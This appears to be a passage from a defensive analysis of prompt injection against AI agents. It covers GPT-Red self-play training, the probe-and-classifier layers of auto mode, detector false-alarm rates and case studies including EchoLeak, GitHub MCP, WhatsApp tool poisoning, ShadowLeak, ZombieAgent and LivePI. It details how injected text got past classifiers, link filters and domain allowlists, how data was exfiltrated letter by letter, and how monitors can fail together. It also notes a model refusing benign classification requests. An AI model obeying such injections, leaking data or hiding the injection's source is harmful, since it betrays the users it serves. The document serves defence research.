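A practical reply to Anthropic's objection is that an attacker can buy access to the same model or product, set up a mailbox like the target's and practise there. The victim receives only the finished email and so cannot detect the failed attempts, although the model's provider might notice them. The attacker's success depends on how well the attack transfers from the copy to the real application.

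The evidence suggests that attackers don't need to know exactly what the user will ask. Hofer and colleagues optimised attacks over several tasks at once and found that they also worked on new tasks and in other types of workplace. Knowledge of the defence helps but doesn't seem essential, since the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without it. But the search involved testing attacks on an agent protected by MELON, so the result doesn't show what happens when the attacker's copy of the agent lacks the defence.

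The model an attacker practises on matters more. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, so practising on a free model that runs on a laptop may help little against a leading commercial one. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. An attacker would therefore do better to practise on a strong commercial model, which anyone can pay to use.

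Anthropic's objection is weakest for popular products, because an attacker can open an account and practise on almost the same system that the victim uses. It is stronger for a company's private agent, whose instructions and tools an outsider would have to guess. The vending machine is the clearest case of an attacker practising on a copy and then succeeding against a live system, but it is only one case, and the copy was unusually good. The developer of a private agent can reasonably suspect that the adaptive success rates overstate the danger from outsiders, but these studies don't show by how much.

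## How much do training and detection help?

An automated attacker can also help train the models it breaks. A model trained on a fixed collection of injections may learn to resist those texts and little else. OpenAI therefore built GPT-Red, the attacker from the vending-machine test, to keep finding new attacks as the target models improved. Developers also add detectors that read incoming text and classifiers that check outgoing tool calls. Training and detection both sharply lowered attack success in 2026 tests, though the size of the reduction depends on the attacker. Detectors also raise false alarms.

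### Training by self-play

In self-play, the attacking model, GPT-Red, trains alongside the models it attacks. Each round starts with one defending model and an ordinary task, such as finding a document or answering an email. The training software picks a point where outside text enters the task, usually a tool result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender post a secret key to a web address. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original tool result. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Eventually it submits a final version, and the software discards the practice runs.

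The software then checks that the attack is realistic. GPT-Red may change only a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it gets no reward for an attack that goes further. If the attack passes, the software inserts it and the defender continues the task from that point. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one if it ignores the injected instruction and finishes the user's task. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and the next round begins.

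The defender earns a reward only if it also finishes the task. Otherwise, a mail assistant could earn one by refusing to open any email, which would protect it from every injection but make it useless.

In OpenAI's first trials with one defender, the attacker often settled on a single narrow type of attack. With many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, it had to find each one's weakness. Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to imitate the defender's own reasoning, so that the defender treated the attacker's plan as something it had already worked out. The training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

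GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then had it write attacks for GPT-5.6 and mixed them with ordinary tasks during that model's reinforcement learning. OpenAI ranked one set of attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it. In November 2025, Anthropic described a related method that exposes Claude to injections in simulated web content and rewards it for recognising them and refusing to comply.

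### Resistance to GPT-Red and to other attackers

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Indirect injections succeeded more often, at rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI continued the same kind of training with its next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the failure rate on indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18.

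OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports these rates per attempt. At a constant 0.21%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts.

The figures may overstate the models' resistance, because they come from the same attacker that supplied the training material. Among the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna did best against GPT-Red and Sol did worst. On Gray Swan's July benchmark of human-written attacks, the order was reversed, and attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol.

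Astra's results show a similar gap. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against it 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, while GPT-Red's succeeded an average of 0.21% of the time per attempt. An average of 0.21% could produce at most a 3.1% success rate within 15 attempts, and only if every scenario were equally easy. A result of 8.5% requires an average of at least 0.59% per attempt, nearly three times GPT-Red's. Selection explains part of this difference, since Gray Swan keeps only attacks that work on many models, while GPT-Red's average includes its failed drafts. But Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, which should have made the attacks less successful.

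Training against GPT-Red seems to help against other attackers. Within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded less than a third as often against Astra as against Sol, although OpenAI changed much else between the two models. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack replayed from the 2025 competition, but those attacks were months old, and the attackers could not adapt them to the model.

GPT-5.6 did worse on other tests. Its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks and on sets of tasks that OpenAI had kept out of its training, including all agentic coding. These figures don't measure everyday risk, because OpenAI chose some of the attacks for how well they worked, and grading errors can prevent any model from reaching 100%. But they show that a model can score almost perfectly on one set of attacks and still fail often on another.

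GPT-Red has gaps too. OpenAI gave it less training on images and on attacks that unfold over several messages, and its indirect attacks could change only one tool result or a few files. It had little training on attacks like a series of emails that each look harmless.

### Probes and auto mode

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and tended to stop paying close attention. Auto mode replaces the requests with two automatic checks, one on what the agent reads and one on what it does.

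A probe checks what the agent reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes as a way to monitor a model with little extra computation, because they reuse calculations the model has already made, so a second language model doesn't have to read the text. When Anthropic's probe flags a file, web page or other tool result, the agent still receives it, with a warning to treat it as suspect and focus on what the user asked for.

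A second language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic) acts as a classifier and checks the agent's actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so hostile text in a tool result cannot influence it directly. Suppose a user asks for a bug fix, and the agent reads a file containing an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address and follows it. The classifier receives only the request for a bug fix and the command to send passwords to an outside server, which is enough reason to block the command.

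The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same evidence before deciding. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions without any attacker, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

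| | Harmless actions blocked | Excessive actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and none of the three tests covered the full path from hostile text to harmful action. Still, the classifier may be better at catching dangerous actions than the people it replaces. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%.

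### Do the two layers fail independently?

Anthropic argues that the probe and the classifier "compound", because an attack has to get past both. How much the second layer adds depends on whether it catches the attacks that the first one fails to stop. The probability that both fail is

P(probe fails) × P(classifier fails, given that the probe failed).

Suppose the classifier misses 5.7% of attacks, as in the exfiltration test, and the probe fails to stop a hypothetical 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.57% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the probe, 5.7% get through, and the probe adds no protection.

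The two layers probably fail somewhat independently, because wording that confuses the probe never reaches the classifier. But an attack can get past both by looking like part of the user's task, and an attacker who can practise will search for attacks that do. If the mail assistant's owner asks it to deal with the landlord's email, a forged request for bank statements may contain nothing that the probe would flag, and sending the statements may look like what the owner wanted.

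Auto mode also lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check by the classifier, because the user can review the changes later. An injection that makes the agent add a backdoor to the project's code may therefore have to get past only the probe and the user's review.

An attack from August 2026 suggests that the two layers can fail together. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code while it was using Opus 5 in auto mode. His main attack worked in three of five runs, and two versions of another attack worked in three and four of five runs. An evaluation commissioned by Anthropic had found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios with ten runs each, but it didn't include Rehberger's attack.

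An attack that succeeds in 60% of runs must get past each layer in at least 60% of them. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few runs, but both layers evidently failed often against Rehberger's attack, even though auto mode had stopped every attack in Anthropic's July browser test. Each step of Rehberger's attack looked reasonable by itself. These results are hard to explain if the layers fail independently, so multiplying their average failure rates would probably overstate the protection.

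Combining a trained model with detectors has worked better. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that tried and combined techniques Anthropic already knew. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards cut the success rate by 80% to 86% on each of four models, including the most resistant. Techniques that Anthropic didn't know about might succeed more often.

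### Prompted and trained detectors

A developer can also detect injections by asking a strong language model whether a page contains one. In BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models this way on 18,350 pages, half of which contained an injection. They also trained their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which has only 0.8 billion parameters. The table shows results for pages in HTML, the code that browsers turn into a visible page. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

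| Detector | Injections caught | Benign pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% | 1.35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.8% | 66.9% |

A detector has to distinguish attacks from the many legitimate instructions on web pages, such as button labels and help text. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score among the prompted models, but it flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of benign pages, depending on the format. Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer but missed about a fifth of the injections. BrowseSafe-Guard beat Astra on both measures and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models. Its false-positive rate rose to 7.40% when the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format.

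Chen and colleagues used 29,500 pairs of pages for training, with the pages in each pair identical except that one contained an injection. They did this to prevent a common error. If most of the attacked pages in a collection come from forums and most of the clean ones from news sites, a detector can score well just by recognising forums.

The detector gives every page a score *s*. For an attacked page *x*⁺ and its clean copy *x*⁻, training minimises

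½[BCE(*s*(*x*⁺), 1) + BCE(*s*(*x*⁻), 0)] + λ ln(1 + exp(*m* − *s*(*x*⁺) + *s*(*x*⁻))).

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as the detector becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The last term is large unless the attacked page scores higher than its copy by roughly the margin *m*, and λ sets the term's weight. The two pages share their topic and layout, so the detector can separate them only by responding to the injection.

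*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that simple statistics about the conversation, mainly how far it had progressed, scored 0.91 to 0.98 on AUROC in a standard test on six agents. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen injected case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Earlier probes had scored 0.93 to 0.98, so a high score doesn't prove that a probe has learned to recognise injections rather than rely on such shortcuts.

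Ready-made detectors can do badly on unfamiliar data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that one detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of indirect injections, while another caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. In the same paper, a language model used as a detector had a detection rate between 11% and 93%, depending on the wording of its prompt.

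BrowseSafe-Guard's test pages came from the same collection as its training pages, so it may do worse on other pages. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) finds that format alone changes false-positive rates and recommends that developers measure those rates on their own agent's tool results. Detection rates would also be lower against an attacker who knows which detector is in use.

### One malicious page in 10,000

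Suppose one in every 10,000 pages that an agent reads contains an injection, and BrowseSafe-Guard checks each page as HTML. In 10,000 pages, it catches an average of 0.98 malicious pages and wrongly flags 1.35% of the 9,999 benign ones, or about 135. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

0.98 / (0.98 + 135) ≈ 0.72%,

or about one in 139. If a share *r* of pages is malicious, and the detector flags a share *d* of malicious pages and a share *a* of benign ones, the general formula is

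*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*a*).

With Astra as the detector, only about one alarm in 1,500 would be real. In the BrowseSafe++ test, where half the pages are malicious, 98.6% of BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms are real, but that share would fall to 42% if one page in 100 were malicious. If one page in 10,000 were malicious, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01% for half its alarms to be real.

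The pages collected for BrowseSafe++ give a rough idea of how a detector performs in practice. Over about a year, a classifier in a deployed browser agent flagged roughly 603,000 pages, and a search for suspicious text patterns added nearly as many. Chen and colleagues removed duplicates and had three language models vote on the rest. The vote confirmed injections on 58,036 pages. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, only about a tenth of its alarms would have been confirmed.

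An agent that stopped at every alarm would interrupt its user often. If errors on different pages are independent, an agent that reads 20 benign pages has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm with BrowseSafe-Guard and 95% with Astra. Adding a warning to the agent's input instead is less disruptive. A developer can also run a fast detector first and send only the flagged pages to a slower one. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, putting probes in front of larger classifiers cuts costs by more than a factor of ten, though the classifiers still have to process every false alarm from the probes.

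### Recognising an injection and obeying it

A model may recognise an injection when asked about it and still obey it during a task. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models classify attacked pages and, in separate runs, carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5.

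A language model judged whether the agents had followed the injections, and it may have counted minor lapses. In the adaptive test, where success meant achieving a fixed goal, the original injections worked on Sonnet 5 in only 2.1% of tasks. But failure to recognise attacks doesn't explain most of the cases in which these models obeyed them. The detection prompt asked only whether the page contained an attack, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to notice the attack without being asked and then resist it. A separate detection step can therefore help even if it uses the same model as the agent, as long as its false alarms are tolerable.

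### What the protection costs

A model can become harder to attack by refusing more requests or doing less. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for these side effects and reported that all normal capabilities were unaffected. It concluded that the gains came from better resistance to malicious instructions, not from refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures to support this. OpenAI later reported that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6, but that test measured general safety behaviour and did not include requests involving injected text.

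OpenAI's conclusion is plausible because the defending models had to finish the user's task to earn their reward. But some tasks, such as installing software from a README, require an agent to follow instructions in a file. General capability tests would reveal worse performance on such tasks only if they included enough of them.

Models can also become less accurate without refusing anything. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) inserts a question into a document and distinguishes three responses. If the user asked for a translation, the model should translate the question too. A model that answers the question has obeyed the injection. A model that omits the question has resisted the injection but produced an incomplete translation, and a test that measures only attack success would count the omission as a good result.

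A model used as a detector can also refuse to answer. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 to classify pages, it refused for 25% to 30% of them. It wrongly flagged 6.5% of the benign HTML pages it did classify. If a developer treated every refusal as an alarm, that rate would rise to 23.6%.

False alarms in auto mode usually do less harm. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. The agent is told the reason for the block and can try another approach, so a single error usually means only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if there is no user interface.

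## How do vulnerabilities in connectors differ from failures of the model?

A typical prompt injection test varies only the attack and the model. The tester gives the model a set of tools, puts a payload into one tool result and checks whether the model follows it. In everyday use of a connector, an attack can also exploit the software around the model. In July 2026, a security company showed that a forged mouse click could start tasks in Anthropic's browser extension, regardless of which of three Claude models was in use.

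### What a model test holds fixed

For the mail assistant, a tester would build a simulated mailbox containing one hostile email and a tool for sending mail. A program would then check whether the model had forwarded the private messages. Models are easy to compare this way because each one gets the same text and tools. But the test assumes that the rest of the application works as intended: the harness labels the hostile email as a tool result, the request really comes from the owner, and nothing leaves the mailbox unless the model calls a tool.

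Those assumptions can fail in a real product. The connector reaches the mailbox with an access token, a credential that lets software act with the owner's rights, and the token often covers far more than the task needs. If the owner has also connected a calendar, a shared drive or a chat service, a stranger's text in one service can affect what the model does in another. Images and link previews that load automatically can also send data out without a tool call, as with the read-only mail assistant.

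MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, supply a description of each tool, which the harness adds to the model's input. The model needs these descriptions to use the tools. Some products also store memories, so text from one conversation can return in another weeks later. Approval screens are a further risk because users can judge only what the screen displays.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found that an outsider could extract confidential data from it by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question later. Aim Labs named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the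 First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes each step.

The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect injected instructions before the main model read anything. Aim Labs worded the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier failed to detect them.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. It searches for material relevant to the employee's question, so it would seldom retrieve an email about a single subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with sections on common topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each. The weakness was in the application's design, which put a stranger's email into the same input as confidential files.

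The main model failed at the next step. It followed the email's instruction to find the most sensitive information in its input and write it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. The model also followed an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee had no indication of where the strange answer came from.

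The remaining steps exploited ordinary software flaws. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed Markdown links in which the address appears separately from the link text. The filter also missed images written this way, which made the attack more dangerous because a browser loads images without a click. The request for the image would carry the stolen text to the attacker's server.

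The remaining protection was that Copilot's web page could load images only from approved domains, so the browser refused to contact the attacker's server directly. Aim Labs searched those domains for a service that would forward the request. It found one in SharePoint, but that worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service had no such condition and would fetch any address it received, which completed the attack.

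*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts, reports that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. It says that Copilot now strips this type of link and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These changes affect what reaches the model, but not how likely it is to follow instructions in the content it receives.

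Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Ravia gives no success rate, so EchoLeak shows that the attack was possible in a major product but not how reliably it worked.

This attack would have failed if the model had ignored the instructions in the email, despite the other flaws. A complete link filter would also have stopped it, even if the model had followed every instruction. But if only the filter were repaired, an attacker could still control what the model wrote and would need just one new way to get the data out.

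### One token for public and private code

Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository on GitHub, a site for hosting code. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the security company used an issue in May 2025 to attack an agent connected to GitHub's official MCP server. The demonstration used Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's desktop app.

The user asked Claude to look at the open issues in a public repository, one of which contained malicious instructions. Claude followed them, read the user's private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, planned move to South America and salary.

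No tool malfunctioned. The user had access to both the public and private repositories, so Claude made only calls that the user had the right to make. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching its server. Invariant recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and has published a rule for its own security software that limits each session to one repository. Under that rule, the payload might still fool Claude, but Claude could not access the private repositories.

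By default, the desktop app asked the user to approve each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and then stop watching what the agent does.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a partial defence. Its MCP server now scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access tokens. This blocks one of the most damaging types of leak, but the scan would probably have missed the personal details in Invariant's demonstration, such as a salary, because they are not credentials.

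### A tool description that changed after approval

In the GitHub attack, the payload arrived in content that a trusted tool had fetched. An attacker can also put the payload in a tool's description, a method known as tool poisoning. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this in April on Cursor, an AI code editor. The researchers connected Cursor to two MCP servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp and a malicious one that offered a random fact of the day.

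When the user installed the malicious server, its tool had a harmless description, and the user approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description, with instructions for the model to change the recipient of any WhatsApp message it sent to the attacker's number and include the user's earlier chats. Cursor didn't notify the user of the change. The agent didn't have to call the tool, because the description was already in the model's input. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have helped, because the server only supplied text.

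Cursor did ask the user to approve the outgoing message, but the approval screen was misleading. It showed the recipient only as a phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong, and the message seemed to be a short greeting. The stolen chats were on the same line, far to the right, where the user would see them only by scrolling. Invariant Labs had shown in an earlier post that a Cursor approval screen could completely hide a stolen SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers.

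Two days after publishing the WhatsApp attack, Invariant Labs added a version that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing a payload, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. This version was somewhat harder because the original wording failed until the researchers made the payload look like the end of one data record followed by new text. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, partly because of training such as OpenAI's instruction hierarchy.

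Poisoned tool descriptions may be especially hard for a model to resist because it cannot ignore all instructions in a description. Legitimate ones explain how and when to use the tool. One malicious description presented its demand as a technical requirement for sending messages. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes another that makes the model send the attacker the whole conversation so far once an everyday phrase such as "thank you" appears.

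Invariant Labs reports no patch for the WhatsApp attack. The developer of Cursor, the program that connects to the servers in this case, is in the best position to provide one. The program could store each approved description, ask the user to approve it again if it changes, and show the full text of every outgoing message. A user who approved a description that was malicious from the start would still be at risk.

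### A leak from OpenAI's servers

EchoLeak sent data out through the employee's browser, where the list of approved domains hindered the attack. A few months later, the security company Radware found an attack on ChatGPT that bypassed the user's computer. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report. The user had connected the agent to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web.

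The attacker sent an email with instructions that the user might never see, for example in white text on a white background. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent read the instructions. It then found an employee's name and address in another message and opened a URL containing them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so network monitoring at the user's company could not detect it. Radware also found no restriction on which sites the agent could contact.

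Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised the request as malicious. Later versions persuaded the model, but it treated the web address as suspicious and searched for it instead of opening it. The researchers learned the name of the browsing tool by asking the agent about its abilities, and they studied the reasoning it displayed. They then told it to use that tool and to retry after errors. The agent sometimes opened the address but left out the personal data, until the researchers told it to encode the data first, supposedly for security. The attack then succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran.

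According to Radware, the encoding worked because the software that carried out the agent's requests received only a harmless-looking string of characters. If that is right, two protections failed in succession. The model accepted a false reason for sending the data, and the software didn't detect the data once it was encoded.

Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. After the fix, ChatGPT would open a web address only exactly as it had received it, with nothing added. By late September, Radware had found a way round this rule, which it announced the following January under the name ZombieAgent (Radware, 2026).

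The new email supplied a separate web address for each letter and digit. The agent spelled out the stolen text by opening these addresses in order, without altering any of them. To keep the characters in order, the attacker can prepare a full set of 36 addresses for each position in the text. A text of *b* letters and digits therefore takes 36*b* addresses, or 720 for 20 characters.

OpenAI's rule stopped the agent from writing data into an address, but the agent's choice of address can also carry information. Each choice among 36 addresses can convey log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits, and a choice between two can convey one bit. As long as an agent has private data and can choose among addresses that an attacker controls, a ban on editing addresses can slow a leak but not prevent it.

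Radware's *ZombieAgent* also describes an attack on ChatGPT's stored memory. The user shared a file containing instructions, and ChatGPT saved them as memories. These memories made it read an email from the attacker and follow the instructions there whenever the user sent a message, even in a new chat. OpenAI had tried to keep connectors and memory separate by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connector, but a chat could still use memory first and a connector afterwards. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, 81 days after Radware's report.

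### A forged click

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. The clearest case of a flaw outside the model was in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate a browser already signed in to the user's accounts.

In April, the security company LayerX found that the extension accepted instructions from any script running on claude.ai, including scripts from other extensions. Anthropic responded in May by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks, with wording built into the extension. The Hacker News (2026) called this a real improvement because attackers could no longer supply their own text. However, three of the tasks had Claude read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

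Another company, Manifold Security, reported on 21 May that other extensions could still start these tasks. Claude for Chrome started a task when it detected a click on a particular button on the page, but didn't check whether the click came from a person or a script. Browsers record the difference, so one extra line of code would reject forged clicks, according to Manifold.

By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on. It also found that a setting in the web address of the extension's side panel could turn off the permission checks. Only the extension could create that address, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit this one.

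The forged click worked equally well with Opus, Sonnet and Fable. A more resistant model would not have helped, because the attack contained no hostile text. Claude was carrying out a task that Anthropic had written, and the only false part was that the user appeared to have requested it. The attack is closer to an ordinary forged request than to indirect prompt injection, which is how Manifold classified it.

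The attack works only if the user has already installed a malicious extension that can run scripts on claude.ai. Manifold demonstrated it by pasting a few lines of code into the browser's console, which showed how to trigger a task but not how to steal the results.

Anthropic closed Manifold's report on the forged click because it was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's earlier report. It closed the side-panel report, saying that the extension uses this setting only for tasks the user has told it to run unattended. In mid-July, The Hacker News unpacked the current version of the extension, eight releases after the one Manifold had examined, and found both weaknesses still there.

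Other companies' products have similar problems. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported that researchers had used a single extension to hijack AI features in five products, including Claude. Some of the demonstrated attacks could access the user's files and the computer's sensors.

### What a better model can and cannot fix

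The table lists the main weaknesses in these cases. "Developer" means whoever builds the application that runs the agent. This may not be the company that trained the model or the one that runs the connected service.

| Weakness | Case | Would a more resistant model prevent the harm? | Can the developer fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside email in the same input as confidential files | EchoLeak | Usually | Yes, but Copilot would answer fewer questions |
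| Incomplete link filter and automatic image loading | EchoLeak | Usually, but the flaws would remain | Yes |
| One token for public and private repositories | GitHub MCP | Usually | Yes, by narrowing the agent's access |
| Tool description that changes after approval | WhatsApp MCP | Sometimes | Yes, by asking for approval again |
| Approval screen that hides part of a message | WhatsApp MCP | Usually, but the screen would still mislead | Yes |
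| Unrestricted browsing with private mail in the input | ShadowLeak | Usually | Yes, but only by limiting where the agent can browse |
| Memories written from a stranger's file | ZombieAgent | Usually | Yes, by not saving instructions from files |
| Forged click accepted as the user's | Claude for Chrome | No | Yes |

Improving the model helps with most of these weaknesses at once, including ones nobody has found yet, but even the most resistant models still obey some injections. Fixing the application can close one route completely, whatever the model does, while leaving others open. Radware reported a way around OpenAI's rule about web addresses less than two months after OpenAI introduced it.

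Some repairs make the product less useful. Checking for a genuine click doesn't limit what the user can do, but an agent restricted to one repository can't compare two, and a research agent limited to approved sites will miss much of the web. Developers also don't control everything they connect. Cursor's developer, for example, can detect when a third party changes a tool description but can't prevent it.

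### OpenAI's "Connectors" test

OpenAI used to publish results from a prompt injection test named "Connectors", which put known attacks into the output of connectors and measured how often the model resisted them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, where 1 means it resisted every attack. In September 2026, OpenAI retired the test, along with a similar one for search and function calls, because recent models scored close to the maximum on both, as Anthropic's models had on the ART benchmark.

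New attacks may still work against a model that has saturated a test. GPT-5.5's score means it failed about one time in 27, but adapted injections succeeded against it on 65.2% of the BrowseSafe-Adapt tasks. OpenAI now uses harder attacks from GPT-Red and Gray Swan.

Testing a model with harder attacks would still not test its connectors. A model that resisted every attack anyone could put into a tool result would get a perfect score, but the forged click would still start a task in Claude for Chrome. The score would also be the same whether the mail connector's token covered one folder or a whole company's correspondence, although the token's scope determines how much an attacker gains from a single success.

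The score doesn't cover later changes to the product, either. A developer can add a connector, start storing memories or load images automatically without changing the model. Each change can create a new way for data to leak, so a developer who relies on the old score has no evidence about the current product.

### Testing a whole live agent

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a complete agent instead. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and handle messages for its owner, on a rented server. They gave it a working Gmail account, accounts on WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, a browser, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They controlled all the accounts, but the agent's emails and payments were real.

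The researchers prepared 169 attacks with five goals, such as sending a summary of the inbox to a stranger, turning off the server's firewall or transferring cryptocurrency. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Where the goal had a concrete effect, they also checked for the sent email, the payment record or the changed setting. The table shows how many attacks succeeded with each of five models.

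| Where the attack arrived (number of attacks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Email (50) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Document on the server (50) | 0 | 6 | 17 | 25 | 15 |
| Online tutorial (50) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Code package (4) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total (169) | 18 | 28 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
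| Success rate | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed only one of the 150 injections in emails, documents and tutorials, but all 15 in group chats. Zhao and colleagues found a likely reason in OpenClaw's code. The harness labelled emails and files as tool results, but it gave every group-chat message the "user" role, the same label as the owner's requests. A stranger in the group could therefore give the agent orders, even from an account that OpenClaw didn't allow to message it privately. OpenClaw separately reserved some tools for the owner, but this didn't stop a stranger's message from influencing the model.

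If a harness labels a stranger's message as the user's, the failure is in the harness, and its developers could fix it by labelling such messages correctly. The mislabelling also undermines training such as the instruction hierarchy, because a model that follows the hierarchy well will follow the stranger's instructions.

Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the test with corrected labels, so they can't say how much difference the labels made. The group-chat attacks were also plain requests addressed to the agent, whereas the attacks in emails and documents used disguises such as a forged approval record. Some models might have obeyed a direct request in a group chat even with the right label.

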